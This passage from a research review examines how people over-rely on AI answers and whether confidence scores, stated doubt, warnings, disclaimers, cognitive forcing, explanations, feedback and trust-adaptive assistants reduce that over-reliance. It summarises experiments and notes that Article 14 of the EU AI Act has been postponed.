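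A score like this is better for deciding what to check than for deciding what to reject. In the earlier example, where an error costs £10 and a £1 check reveals 70% of errors, checking an answer marked 65% avoids £2.45 of losses on average, while checking one marked 95% avoids only 35p, less than the check costs. A user without scores would have reason to check all 100 answers and would find 14 errors, whereas a user with scores could find about 12 by checking only the 50 doubtful ones.

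Companies face the same trade-off if they withhold doubtful answers. In a simulation by Yona and colleagues, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the right answers when the AUC was 0.71, and still about 28% when it was 0.85.

### Scores that changed reliance but not results

An early experiment showed that people can use scores without making better decisions. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 online workers to predict whether people in 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000 a year. The workers saw eight facts about each person, such as age, occupation and marital status. They made their own prediction and then chose between it and the AI's. Half of the workers had to choose without seeing the AI's prediction. Half of all the workers also saw a score, worded as the number of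 times out of ten that the AI was right about similar people. Workers earned five cents for each right answer and lost two for each wrong one.

The 40 cases were spread evenly over scores from 50% to 100%. Workers who saw no scores chose the AI's prediction about equally often whatever its confidence. Workers who saw scores chose it much more often when its confidence was above 80%, and seemed to choose it slightly less often when it was below 60%. But their final predictions were no more accurate than those of workers who saw no scores.

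Zhang and colleagues suggest that this was because the cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for people. The AI was right 75% of the time and the workers 65%, and the workers were less accurate than the AI at every level of AI confidence. When they kept their own answer because the AI's score was low, that answer was usually even less likely to be right. When the score was high, they seldom disagreed with the AI, so there was little to gain from following it more often.

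On a yes-or-no question, a calibrated score never falls below 50%, because the AI would then choose the other answer. So a low score is a reason to reject the AI's answer only if the user's own judgment is more likely to be right. Zhang and colleagues tried to give workers this advantage by hiding marital status from the AI in half of the groups and telling the workers that the AI lacked it. This lowered the AI's accuracy only from 84% to 83% in general testing and did not make the scores more useful. The experiment had only nine people in each of its eight groups, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

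### "Somewhat" and "highly" confident advice

In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) tested confidence scores on people who could often choose better than the AI when its confidence was lower. They had 131 students choose the better of two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions. An automated aid recommended one of the vehicles and was right 75% of the time. During practice without the aid, the students chose correctly about 83% of the time.

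About half of the students also saw whether the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and had learned that these labels meant 90% and 60%. Each label appeared on half of the missions, and the aid was right on exactly 90% and 60% of them. The labels were therefore calibrated, and 80% of the aid's errors had the lower one. They still made no detectable difference overall:

| | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
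|---|---|---|
| Students without labels | 88% | 27% |
| Students with labels, all missions | 89% | 28% |
| – "somewhat confident" | 87% | 26% |
| – "highly confident" | 91% | 36% |

Students accepted advice more readily when it was marked "highly confident" and took longer over advice marked "somewhat confident". But with either label, they were no better at telling right advice from wrong than students who saw no labels. They rejected hardly any more of the wrong advice marked "somewhat confident", and they accepted more of the wrong advice marked "highly confident".

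Accepting highly confident advice was reasonable, since a student who followed all of it would have been right on 90% of those missions. The students' actual follow rates imply that they were right on about 88%. A good score can thus improve results by encouraging people to stop checking the AI where it is strong, but they will then miss the few errors it makes there. If those errors are very harmful, the better overall results may not justify missing them.

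Tatasciore and colleagues also varied how much the aid revealed about its reasoning. In half of the missions, students saw how it had scored each vehicle on speed, fuel use and the risk of discovery, and which conditions, such as rain, it had taken into account. This extra information helped them decide faster and better tell right advice from wrong (d′ rose from about 1.8 to 2.2). But they improved only at accepting right advice, which they followed 91% of the time instead of about 86%. Like the labels, the extra information didn't help them reject wrong advice, which they followed about as often as before.

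A 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, which Tatasciore and colleagues describe, had a better result. Pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft were less likely to follow wrong advice if they saw the system's current confidence than if they knew only its overall reliability. The advice was right 89% of the time when confidence was high and 25% of the time when it was low. Some pilots said they always rejected low-confidence advice, which was a good rule there even though it meant rejecting some correct advice. The students couldn't use such a simple rule, because even the less confident advice they received was right more often than not.

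Other results are mixed too. *PaperTrail* (2026) reports that highlighting an AI's confidence helped users catch errors in one laboratory study. In another, marking the uncertain tokens in a language model's answer reduced over-reliance, but users often took longer and did not reliably get better at relying on the right answers. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a study of breast cancer diagnosis, found that low AI confidence reduced agreement with the AI and lengthened diagnosis. Reduced agreement helps only in cases where the AI is wrong.

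### Scores that are too high or too low

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested what happens when scores are miscalibrated. Participants identified photographs as New York, Chicago or San Francisco. They answered first, saw an AI's answer and confidence score, and could then change their answer. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average score was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. The 126 participants in the first experiment got no feedback on which answers were right.

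A second experiment with another 126 people added help during ten practice photographs. The researchers told participants outright whether the AI was underconfident, calibrated or overconfident. After each photograph they said whether the participant's final answer was correct, and at the end of the practice they gave the AI's overall accuracy. Converting the published rates into counts gives these averages per person for the 30 photographs that followed:

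| Average score | Help in practice | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | No | 3.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 70% (matches accuracy) | No | 5.7 | 2.1 | 3.6 |
| 80% (overconfident) | No | 5.6 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| 60% (underconfident) | Yes | 4.1 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 70% (matches accuracy) | Yes | 5.7 | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| 80% (overconfident) | Yes | 4.1 | 1.7 | 2.4 |

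Without help, people abandoned more of their right answers when the scores were overconfident, and did not correct more of their wrong ones. Underconfident scores made them miss good advice. Only 26% of those using the overconfident AI recognised that its scores were too high, and only 29% of those using the underconfident AI recognised that its scores were too low.

That is not surprising, because even someone who knew the outcome of all ten practice photographs would have seen seven right answers, which is consistent with an accuracy of 80%. Likewise, Jones and colleagues found that people relied heavily on a chatbot at first and cut back only when they got feedback that it was wrong.

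With help, about three-quarters of participants recognised the miscalibration. Those with the overconfident AI changed half as many right answers to wrong ones as people without help, but they also corrected fewer wrong answers, so their net gain was almost the same. They trusted the AI's answers less, as well as its confidence scores, although its accuracy had not changed. Their average trust in the answers was 4.4 out of 7, compared with 5.2 among people without help. They could instead have subtracted ten points from each score and otherwise relied on the AI as much as people without help did.

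All participants in the experiments saw scores, so the results do not show whether even the best scores were better than none. Li and colleagues also defined calibration by comparing only the average score with overall accuracy. Individual scores varied by up to 15 points around the average, and under this definition they did not have to be higher on right answers than on wrong ones.

### What users can tell without a score

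Chatbots do not usually display their internal confidence, so users have to judge an answer by its text. To measure how much information this loses, Steyvers and colleagues showed 122 people answers from three language models, each with an explanation, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People's estimates had an AUC of 0.59 to 0.60, only a little better than guessing, while the models' internal confidence in the same answers reached 0.75 to 0.78. On multiple-choice questions, people also overestimated the models' accuracy. In another experiment, longer explanations raised people's confidence without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

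A displayed score could give users information they can't see for themselves, but they may still be unable to act on it. Steyvers and colleagues matched the wording of explanations to the model's confidence, without showing a number. Participants became better at judging which of the model's answers were right, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Most participants lacked specialist knowledge. Across the multiple-choice experiments, when they chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

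Zhang and colleagues met the same obstacle in the census task, because knowing that an answer is doubtful does not give a person a better one. Participants in both experiments had to rely on their own knowledge, whereas the traveller in the passport example could check the immigration authority's website after seeing a score of 60%. Experiments that forbid looking things up may therefore underestimate how useful scores are in ordinary life.

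### Do trusting users respond differently?

People with high general trust might use a score as intended, ignore it, or take its presence as a further reason to trust the AI. Few researchers have tested which of these they do. The invented figures below show how the three responses would differ, taking the share of wrong answers that high-trust users accept:

| Response of high-trust users | No score | Score of 60% | Score of 90% |
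|---|---|---|---|
| Use the score | 60% | 45% | 75% |
| Ignore it | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Take its presence as reassurance | 60% | 70% | 80% |

To tell these apart, researchers would have to measure general trust beforehand, show scores to a random half of participants, and compare how much low and high scores change acceptance at each level of trust. The existing experiments were not designed to do this. Zhang and colleagues inferred trust from people's choices and did not measure it as a trait. Tatasciore and colleagues asked only about trust in the aid. Li and colleagues asked about general attitudes to AI, including whether AI systems can be trustworthy, but used the answers as a control variable and to check that the groups were similar.

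In Li and colleagues' second experiment, people who trusted the AI's answers also tended to trust its confidence scores, with a correlation of 0.65. People with high general trust in automation may likewise believe the scores. If so, low scores might reduce their reliance on the AI more than they reduce sceptics' reliance, and overconfident scores would mislead them more. But both ratings concerned one AI and came from the same questionnaire, so how much people liked that AI overall could explain the correlation.

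Some evidence also suggests that scores reassure people. In *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust*, Kim, Marshall and colleagues (2025) had 30 pharmacists check 100 images of filled medicine bottles with an AI that was right 82% of the time. Half of the pharmacists saw a chart of 50 probability estimates for the drug the AI had identified. These pharmacists trusted the AI more by the end.

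The result is fragile. The paper describes its tests as two-tailed, but its reported p-value of 0.04 fits a one-tailed test. The t statistic of 1.854 with 28 degrees of freedom gives a two-tailed p of about 0.07. Tatasciore and colleagues found no reliable effect of confidence labels on trust.

Trust rose more among pharmacists who saw the chart than among the others when the AI approved a correct drug, and fell more when it approved a wrong one, so the chart did not simply make them more trusting. Kim and colleagues measured general trust with a six-item questionnaire before the task, but they describe no analysis comparing pharmacists with high and low general trust. With 15 people per display, such a comparison would have been unlikely to detect any but a very large difference.

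Any effect of general trust on how people use scores may be small. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier studies in which people's propensity to trust did not predict their reliance on AI, and focuses instead on trust in the AI at the time of each decision. Scores might also change users' confidence in their own judgment. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) examines whether this self-confidence shifts with the confidence an AI displays, as it does among people who make decisions in groups. If people rely on automation when they trust it more than themselves, as Lee and Moray propose, such a shift would change reliance even if trust in the AI stayed the same.

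Even if everyone believed a confidence score, it might not close the gap between trusting and sceptical users. The score would give both groups the same expectations of an answer, but in Biswas and colleagues' delegation experiment, more trusting people let the AI answer more often than others with the same expectations.

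## Do stated doubts, warnings and disclaimers help?

Chatbots seldom show confidence scores, so most of what users learn about how far to trust an answer comes in words. In experiments, words of doubt and warnings have usually led people to accept somewhat fewer wrong answers, but people still accept many. Such words come in three main forms:

- Stated doubt is part of an answer and concerns that answer alone, as in "I'm not sure, but you seem to need six months left on your passport".
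- A warning comes before use and concerns the whole system, as in "20% of this system's recommendations are wrong".
- A standing disclaimer is a fixed line on every page, such as "AI can make mistakes".

Of the three, only stated doubt varies between answers, so only it can show a user which answers to check. A warning can lead people to check more by lowering the accuracy they expect, but it applies equally to every answer. A standing disclaimer adds no information after the first reading, so at best it works as a reminder.

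### Doubt within an answer

In September 2023, researchers gave 404 people in the United States eight hard yes-or-no questions about medicine. Participants could look up anything. One group had no AI, and the others saw answers adapted from Microsoft's Copilot, four right and four wrong. For two of these groups, half of the answers opened with doubt, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") or impersonally ("It's unclear, but it seems like").

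The table shows how often, on average, people's final answers matched the AI's. The sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c) are calculated from those averages, so they are approximate. For the group without AI, the figures show how often people reached the AI's answers on their own.

| | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI that never stated doubt | 88.5% | 67.0% | 0.76 | −0.82 |
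| First-person group, answers without doubt | 92.2% | 56.4% | 1.26 | −0.79 |
| First-person group, answers with doubt | 89.2% | 48.0% | 1.29 | −0.59 |
| Impersonal group, answers without doubt | 94.8% | 67.2% | 1.18 | −1.04 |
| Impersonal group, answers with doubt | 83.1% | 52.0% | 0.91 | −0.50 |
| No AI | 77.9% | 35.3% | 1.15 | −0.20 |

Within each group, stated doubt made people less ready to accept an answer but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers had attached doubt to right and wrong answers equally often, so it gave no clue about which answers were wrong.

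Overall, people who saw first-person doubt got 73% of the questions right, compared with 64% for people whose AI never expressed doubt. They also accepted fewer wrong answers when the AI sounded sure, possibly because seeing doubt on some answers made them more careful with all of them. However, this breakdown by right and wrong answers was exploratory, and the group that saw impersonal doubt showed no such carryover.

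Stated doubt can make people more selective about which answers they rely on if it prompts them to check. Participants reported doing their own internet search for 34% of the answers with first-person doubt and 23% of those without. In a preliminary experiment on chatbot citations, doubt also led people to check the citations more often. It reduced their use of answers whose citations didn't match, but had little effect on their use of the others.

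The evidence that first-person doubt ("I'm not sure") works better than impersonal doubt ("It's unclear") is weak. People who saw impersonal doubt were 68% accurate, which was not reliably different from those who saw first-person doubt or no doubt. First-person doubt made people less inclined to use the system (2.9 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.3 when the AI never expressed doubt), so a company that wants people to keep using its chatbot has some reason to avoid first-person doubt.

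### Does the doubt fall on the errors?

First-person doubt led to about 3 fewer correct decisions for every 100 right answers that carried it, and about 8 more for every 100 wrong ones. If people always responded this way, it would help only when less than about 74% of the answers carrying it were right. For impersonal doubt, the limit would be about 57%. If a model is right 95% of the time and expresses doubt at random, that doubt would therefore make its users slightly less accurate.

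Suppose an AI gives 100 answers, gets 80 right, and expresses first-person doubt about 30 of the 100. If those 30 are chosen at random, they will include about six of the 20 errors, and users will lose slightly more correct decisions than they gain. If the 30 include 15 of the errors, users will gain about 0.8 correct decisions in 100, which is still a small improvement because they react so mildly to the doubt.

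People may react far more strongly to other wording. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), an early study of how language models express certainty, found that people relied on answers opening with "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, compared with 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". All the percentages are multiples of four, so each phrase may have had only 25 ratings. In the medical experiment, by contrast, people still agreed with about 70% of the answers that expressed doubt. But that figure includes people who looked the question up and reached the same conclusion, and even people without AI gave the same answer as the AI 58% of the time.

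To test whether a model uses less confident wording when it is wrong, researchers first need to know how much confidence each phrase conveys. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) describes one way to collect phrases for this. A language model receives a question with its correct answer and writes 50 versions of that answer, ten at each of five levels from high confidence to a refusal to reply. People then annotate these versions, and researchers can use the resulting scale to compare the confidence of a model's wording with its accuracy, as they do with numerical confidence scores.

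Stated doubts can in principle be well placed, since Steyvers and colleagues helped people judge a model's answers by matching the wording to the model's internal confidence. But the researchers added that wording themselves, so their result doesn't show that chatbots choose suitable words unaided. The phrases models used in 2023 are also a poor guide to the ones they use in late 2026.

### Warnings before use

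Vicente and Matute (2026) tested warnings in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, using the tissue-sample task from their earlier work. In this task, an AI always mislabels one mix of cells. Participants classified 60 samples with the AI, which mislabelled ten of them, and then 25 without it.

In the first experiment, 175 students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, that 80% were correct, or nothing about its accuracy. In the second, 198 adults read that AI can help to reduce human error, and half of them also read that it is "not infallible" and can be biased. The third experiment repeated this with 243 people and added a group who read the warning but worked without AI. These are the approximate error rates on the kind of sample that the AI mislabelled:

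| Experiment | Information | Errors with AI | Errors after its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 2 | Warning | 17% | 14% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | Warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | Warning, no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

Vicente and Matute's data don't establish their conclusion that stating the error rate works better than stating the accuracy. The "20% wrong" group made reliably fewer errors than the uninformed group only in the second half of the work with AI. The difference between the two wordings in that half could easily be chance (p = 0.997). Earlier experiments by Kim and Song, which Vicente and Matute cite, also found no difference between the two.

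In the third experiment, the warning made no significant difference while the AI was present. After the AI was removed, unwarned participants differed significantly from people who had never used it, but warned participants did not. Vicente and Matute take this as evidence that the warning protected people from learning the AI's bias. But warned and unwarned participants again did not differ significantly when compared directly.

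The second and third experiments used the same warning, so combining their results, weighted by precision, gives a better estimate of its effect. In the combined estimate, the warning lowered errors by about 9 percentage points while the AI was present (95% confidence interval 1 to 16) and by about 12 points afterwards (5 to 18). The warning probably helps, but in the third experiment people who had read it still made eight times as many errors with the AI as people working alone.

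Warned participants followed the AI's correct labels about as often as the others did. They may have been better at telling correct labels from wrong ones, but the task can't confirm this, because people classify most of the samples correctly on their own. Someone who ignored the AI would therefore also appear to accept its correct labels and reject its wrong ones. On a harder task, the same person would miss a good deal of correct advice.

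The uninformed students in the first experiment estimated the AI's error rate most accurately, at 22% when the true figure was 17%, yet they followed the most errors. Evidently, people can know roughly how often a system fails without spotting its individual errors.

Vicente and Matute also tested whether the type of error matters. They expected people to follow the AI more readily when it called a healthy sample diseased, because missing a disease seems worse. In the second experiment, unwarned participants made more errors of this type (35%, compared with 24% for missed disease), but neither the effect of error type nor its interaction with the warning was significant. The third experiment also found no significant effect (p = 0.06). The participants were not doctors and no patient was at risk, so they may have had little reason to treat the two errors differently.

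### More checking without better choices

Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) measured checking directly in *Check the box!*. They asked 93 people, mostly psychology students, to choose the best five of ten applicants for each of two jobs, using a dashboard that rated the applicants. In each task, the dashboard overrated two applicants and underrated one. Participants could find these errors only by opening the pages with further details.

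One group read that similar systems make errors and that it was essential to check all relevant information. Another read that data protection law made them responsible for the decision and that they would have to explain it afterwards. A control group read only about how the dashboard worked.

The error warning increased some kinds of checking. In the first task, warned participants opened about 15 of the more detailed pages, compared with 8 in the control group. In the second, they spent 32 seconds reading interviews between applicants and a chatbot, compared with 15 seconds in the control group. But they chose about as many suitable applicants as the control group, averaging 4.39 out of 5 in both tasks, compared with 4.10 and 4.46. Scores this high left little room to improve, and a small benefit could not be detected with groups of about 30 people.

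Warned participants also rated their own decisions more highly. Part of this higher rating was accurate, because two of the four statements in the rating concerned how thoroughly people had checked, and warned participants had checked more. The warnings could still have created some false confidence.

The message about responsibility made people feel more responsible but did not make them check more. Kupfer and colleagues suggest that people in experiments already expect someone to evaluate them, which may have reduced the difference between groups.

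### Disclaimers that never change

None of these experiments tested a disclaimer that stays on screen, like the line beneath a chat box. The general warning in Vicente and Matute's Deusto experiments is the closest in content, but participants saw it once, on a separate screen, just before they began. A chat box disclaimer competes with the answer for attention and looks the same whether the answer is right or wrong.

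The effect of a disclaimer may well fade over time. Parasuraman and Riley found that operators may ignore an alarm after many false ones. If a chatbot is right 95% of the time, a user who heeds the disclaimer and checks every answer will find nothing wrong 19 times out of 20. People may also doubt the motive behind the disclaimer. In the medical experiment, a few participants thought the AI expressed doubt to avoid liability or because it was banned from giving medical advice. Anyone who reads a disclaimer that way has little reason to check the answer.

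The effect of a warning may fade quickly. In the first Deusto experiment, errors rose from the first half of the work with AI to the second among uninformed students, but stayed fairly steady among students who had read an error or accuracy rate. In the third experiment, errors rose among both warned and unwarned participants. Each session lasted only about 15 minutes.

### Do warnings reach people with high general trust?

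A warning could affect trusting people more than others, because it contradicts more of what they expect. It could also affect them less, if they dismiss it as a formality. Or it could make everyone more cautious to the same degree, leaving the difference between more and less trusting people in place. Suppose a warning multiplies everyone's odds of accepting a wrong answer by 0.6. A user who accepted 80% of wrong answers would then accept 71%, and one who accepted 40% would accept 29%. Even with the warning, the first user would accept far more wrong answers than the second did without it.

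The experiments do not show which of these happens. The researchers in the medical experiment asked about trust in the AI only after the task. Kupfer and colleagues measured conscientiousness and affinity for technology, but not trust.

In all three Deusto experiments, people who followed more of the AI's errors reported more trust in AI in healthcare (correlations of 0.37, 0.35 and 0.42). Vicente and Matute asked about this trust after the task and did not test whether it changed the warning's effect. In the third experiment, warned participants had a mean error rate of 32% with a standard deviation of 38 points, so some must have followed most of the AI's errors despite the warning. The warning hardly affected reported trust, which averaged 6.2 out of 9 with it and 6.3 without it. These results would be expected if the warning had little effect on the most trusting users, but they could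 equally arise if people came to trust the AI after following it.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, on human oversight, requires providers to supply high-risk AI systems in a way that helps overseers stay aware of automation bias. Paragraph 4(b) describes this bias as the "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output (European Commission, *Article 14*), and gives special weight to systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions. Other parts of paragraph 4 require that overseers can understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system.

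Making people aware of errors may achieve little by itself. Kupfer and colleagues raised people's awareness of errors without improving their choices, and reminding people of their legal responsibility did not even increase checking. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Even a well-worded warning from the system's maker can fail if a hospital gives staff only two minutes per case.

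Article 14 does not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains that the obligations for high-risk systems in areas such as employment, education and credit were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI in products such as medical devices and toys, the date is now 2 August 2028. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national oversight as reasons for the postponement.

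According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the high-risk rules will generally apply to systems already on the market by those dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A separate duty to inform people that they are interacting with an AI system has applied since 2 August 2026. It also covers ordinary chatbots, but people can know that an answer comes from an AI without realising that it may be wrong.

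## What else reduces over-reliance, and should it be fitted to the user's trust?

Warnings and confidence scores rely on users to act on what they read. Other measures change the task by rewarding users for correct answers, making them think before they accept the AI's answer, or making that answer easier to check. Some researchers have also tried giving trusting and sceptical users different kinds of help.

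### Pay and immediate feedback

In their third study, Shaw and Nave gave 450 people the same kind of reasoning puzzles as before, with the same optional chatbot, which was sometimes wrong. About half earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had got it right. The others got neither the rewards nor the feedback. Everyone also did one puzzle without the chatbot.

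| | No pay or feedback | Pay and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right answers after opening the chat | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Rejected wrong answers after opening the chat | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.31 | 1.22 |
| Criterion (c) | −1.00 | −0.81 |
| Solved the puzzle without the chatbot | 42% | 64% |
| Solved puzzles when the AI was right | 69% | 81% |
| Solved puzzles when the AI was wrong | 31% | 46% |

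Pay and feedback made people much better at telling right answers from wrong ones (d′) but only slightly changed how ready they were to accept answers in general (c), based on values calculated from the follow rates. This pattern is unusual; stated doubt mostly makes people less ready to accept any answer.

They probably did this by thinking harder about the puzzles, since they also solved more without the chatbot. Feedback may also have taught them that the obvious answer to this kind of puzzle is usually wrong, which would help little with a different kind of question, such as one about visas. People with pay and feedback still scored 19 points lower when the AI was wrong than when they had no chatbot, compared with 12 points lower in the other group. That difference is within the margin of error, but there is no sign that pay and feedback reduced the harm from the AI's errors.

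The same people got both pay and feedback, so the study cannot separate their effects. Other experiments suggest that feedback matters more. Pay alone helped only a little in the film experiments, and Beck and colleagues found no benefit from a bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants. Feedback alone made the misleading chatbot in Jones and colleagues' experiment much less persuasive.

People usually lack feedback when they use a chatbot. If something could reliably mark each answer as right or wrong on the spot, they would hardly need to judge the answers themselves. The traveller with the short passport finds out about the mistake at the airport, and a manager may never find out that a rejected applicant was the better one. Employers can partly make up for this by mixing cases with known answers into the work and telling staff how they did. Beck and colleagues similarly suggest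 planting errors throughout a task to see whether reviewers catch them.

Shaw and Nave do not report whether pay and feedback helped trusting participants as much as sceptical ones.

### Making people think before they accept

Cognitive forcing adds steps to an interface that make users think before they see or accept AI output. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt hasty judgments. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions with 199 online workers. The workers looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements, with figures for flavour and carbohydrates, but on a quarter of the questions it suggested replacing the wrong ingredient.

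In the forcing versions, people had to click a button to see the AI's suggestion, answer before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it. Other participants saw the suggestion immediately, and some also saw a confidence score when the AI was unsure. Another group had no AI.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: followed it on which ingredient to replace | – | 64% | 48% |
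| AI wrong: chose the right ingredient to replace | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All questions: chose the right ingredient to replace | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| All questions: both choices right | 17% | 35% | 33% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance on the AI when people chose which ingredient to remove, though they still did much worse on these questions than people without AI. On the full decision, which also included choosing a replacement, over-reliance fell from 30% to 26%, a difference that could easily be chance. The three forcing designs did not differ detectably from one another.

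Overall results did not improve, apparently because people also became less likely to follow some good suggestions. A rough estimate from the averages is that, when the AI was right, the share of people choosing the right ingredient fell from about 72% to 67%. If those rates held elsewhere, forcing would do more harm than good once the AI was right more than about 80% of the time. This loss is a reason not to add forcing to every answer from an accurate system.

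These designs are also more common in research than their name suggests. Most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed made people answer before seeing advice, so the rates of over-reliance come from people who had already been made to think. Shaw and Nave's participants had to open a chat to see the AI's answer, much like the button in the meal experiment, and they still followed most of its wrong answers.

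Buçinca and colleagues conclude that cognitive forcing mainly benefited people with a high need for cognition, who enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct decisions from 2% to 11% in this group and from 3% to about 6% among the rest. Only the first increase was statistically significant, but the paper doesn't test the difference between the groups, and the standard errors suggest that this difference could be due to chance. The two groups improved by nearly the same amount, 21 and 17 points, at choosing which ingredient to remove.

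The difference in which designs people liked was clearer. Participants with a high need for cognition trusted the forcing designs less than the simple ones (3.56 against 3.89 on a five-point scale) and were less keen to use them often. The other participants rated both kinds about the same. Overall, participants did best on the cases the AI got wrong when they used the designs they trusted and liked least. A company that chooses an interface by user ratings will therefore tend to choose one that leads users to accept more of the AI's errors.

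Over-reliance is harder to reduce in writing, because people want to keep going without interruption. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) notes that most measures against over-reliance have targeted decisions with right and wrong options. It tests a gentler measure that shows writers values the AI may hold. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which also concerns writing, warns that too much friction can add mental load and lower performance.

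### When rejecting an answer takes more work

Extra effort can also increase over-reliance if people must make it to reject an answer. In Beck and colleagues' emissions task, participants accepted more incorrect figures when they had to enter the correct figure for each one they flagged.

But they also rejected fewer correct figures, so their accuracy did not suffer. They were right 68% of the time, compared with 66% for participants who only had to flag errors, and the difference disappeared in the full statistical model. Four of the seven scored figures were wrong, so for accuracy to hold steady, false alarms must have fallen by more percentage points than missed errors rose. The requirement would probably have improved overall accuracy with an AI that is usually right, but it would still be a bad rule where a missed error is dangerous.

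Ordinary chatbots have the same imbalance, because users can accept an answer with no work but have to find another one if they reject it. Beck and colleagues recommend having some people judge the AI's output and others correct what the first group flags. A company could also make acceptance take some work, for example by asking reviewers to click on the table cell that supports each figure they approve.

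### Explanations that make checking cheaper

An explanation can help people find an error or persuade them that there is none. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 experiments and concluded that explanations may make a system more acceptable but often don't improve decisions. Explanations can overload people if they are very technical, or give them too little to check if they are very simple.

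*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) shows when explanations do help. Participants solved mazes with an AI's help. When the task was hard, explanations reduced over-reliance compared with showing only the AI's answer. When the explanations were hard to understand, people used them less and over-relied more. A bonus for doing the task properly reduced over-reliance, unlike the bonus in the emissions task. People were also willing to give up money for an AI whose explanations were easier to follow. The paper concludes that over-reliance is partly a strategic choice, in which people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit.

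The earlier checking formula gives the same result. For someone who expects 88% accuracy, the £1 check in that example saves only 84p on average, so it isn't worth doing. An explanation that cuts the cost of checking to 50p makes the check worthwhile. But if the explanation also sounds so convincing that the person now expects 95% accuracy, the saving falls to 35p and even the 50p check isn't worth doing.

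In the passport example, a paragraph explaining how carefully Indonesia controls its borders would make the chatbot's answer sound better without helping anyone check it. A link to the six-month rule on the immigration authority's website would let the user find the error in seconds. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites research in which explanations raised trust in both right and wrong suggestions, while sources helped people accept the right ones and reject the wrong ones. Sources don't always prevent over-reliance, however. Chanda and colleagues found that some physicians gave up right answers after judging that a citation supported the AI.

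The same arithmetic suggests why making checks cheaper may not get the most trusting users to check. Someone who expects 95% accuracy has reason to check only if it costs less than 35p.

### Short courses on AI

Training could help if people over-rely because they don't know how AI systems fail. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), school students who attended a short workshop handled a language model better in a science task two days later. One test was whether they accepted a suggested prompt that left out information the task required. Noticing an incomplete question is a different skill from noticing a wrong answer. The students all came from one school, and attendance depended on their class schedules, so the groups may already have differed in scientific ability.

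A short course could backfire if it teaches people what AI can do but not where it fails. Romeo and Conti conclude from Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft experiment that moderate knowledge of AI leads to over-reliance, but the experiment is weak evidence for that.

Training also has to work long after the lesson, when the user is busy with something else. Buçinca and colleagues cite studies of medical diagnosis in which steps taken at the time of the decision improved doctors' accuracy more than teaching them about bias in advance.

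### Interfaces that respond to trust

All these measures treat users alike, although trusting and sceptical users tend to make opposite mistakes. A counter-argument that stops a trusting user from accepting a wrong answer may push a sceptical user to reject a right one. In *Adjust for Trust*, Tejas Srinivasan and Jesse Thomason tested an assistant that adapts its behaviour to the user's trust.

Participants worked through 30 problems. Members of the public answered school science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms. For each problem, people answered alone, saw the AI's answer and confidence score, gave a final answer and learned which answer was right. They then rated from 0 to 10 how much they trusted the AI to help them. This is a measure of system trust, and it set what the assistant did next:

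| Last trust rating | What the assistant added to its answer and score |
|---|---|
| 0–4 | A supporting explanation of three or four sentences |
| 5–8 | Nothing |
| 9–10 | A counter-explanation, giving one or two reasons why the answer might be wrong |

Without any such help, doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% when it was higher.

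When trust was high, counter-explanations reduced over-reliance by 10–23%, depending on the task, and when trust was low, supporting explanations reduced under-reliance by 13–31%. In another version, making people with high trust wait ten seconds before giving a final answer also reduced over-reliance. Telling people with low trust that the AI was "thinking" for ten seconds did not help.

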